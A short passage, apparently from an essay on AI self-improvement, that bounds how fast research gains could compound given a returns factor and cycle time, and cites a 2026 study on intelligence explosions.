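where τ is the time for an improvement to come back as a better research model. With R = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, gains could grow by at most 44 per cent a year. A three-month cycle would raise this to about 107 per cent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about the most extreme forecasts, in which capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date: this cannot happen unless the time for each round rapidly approaches zero.
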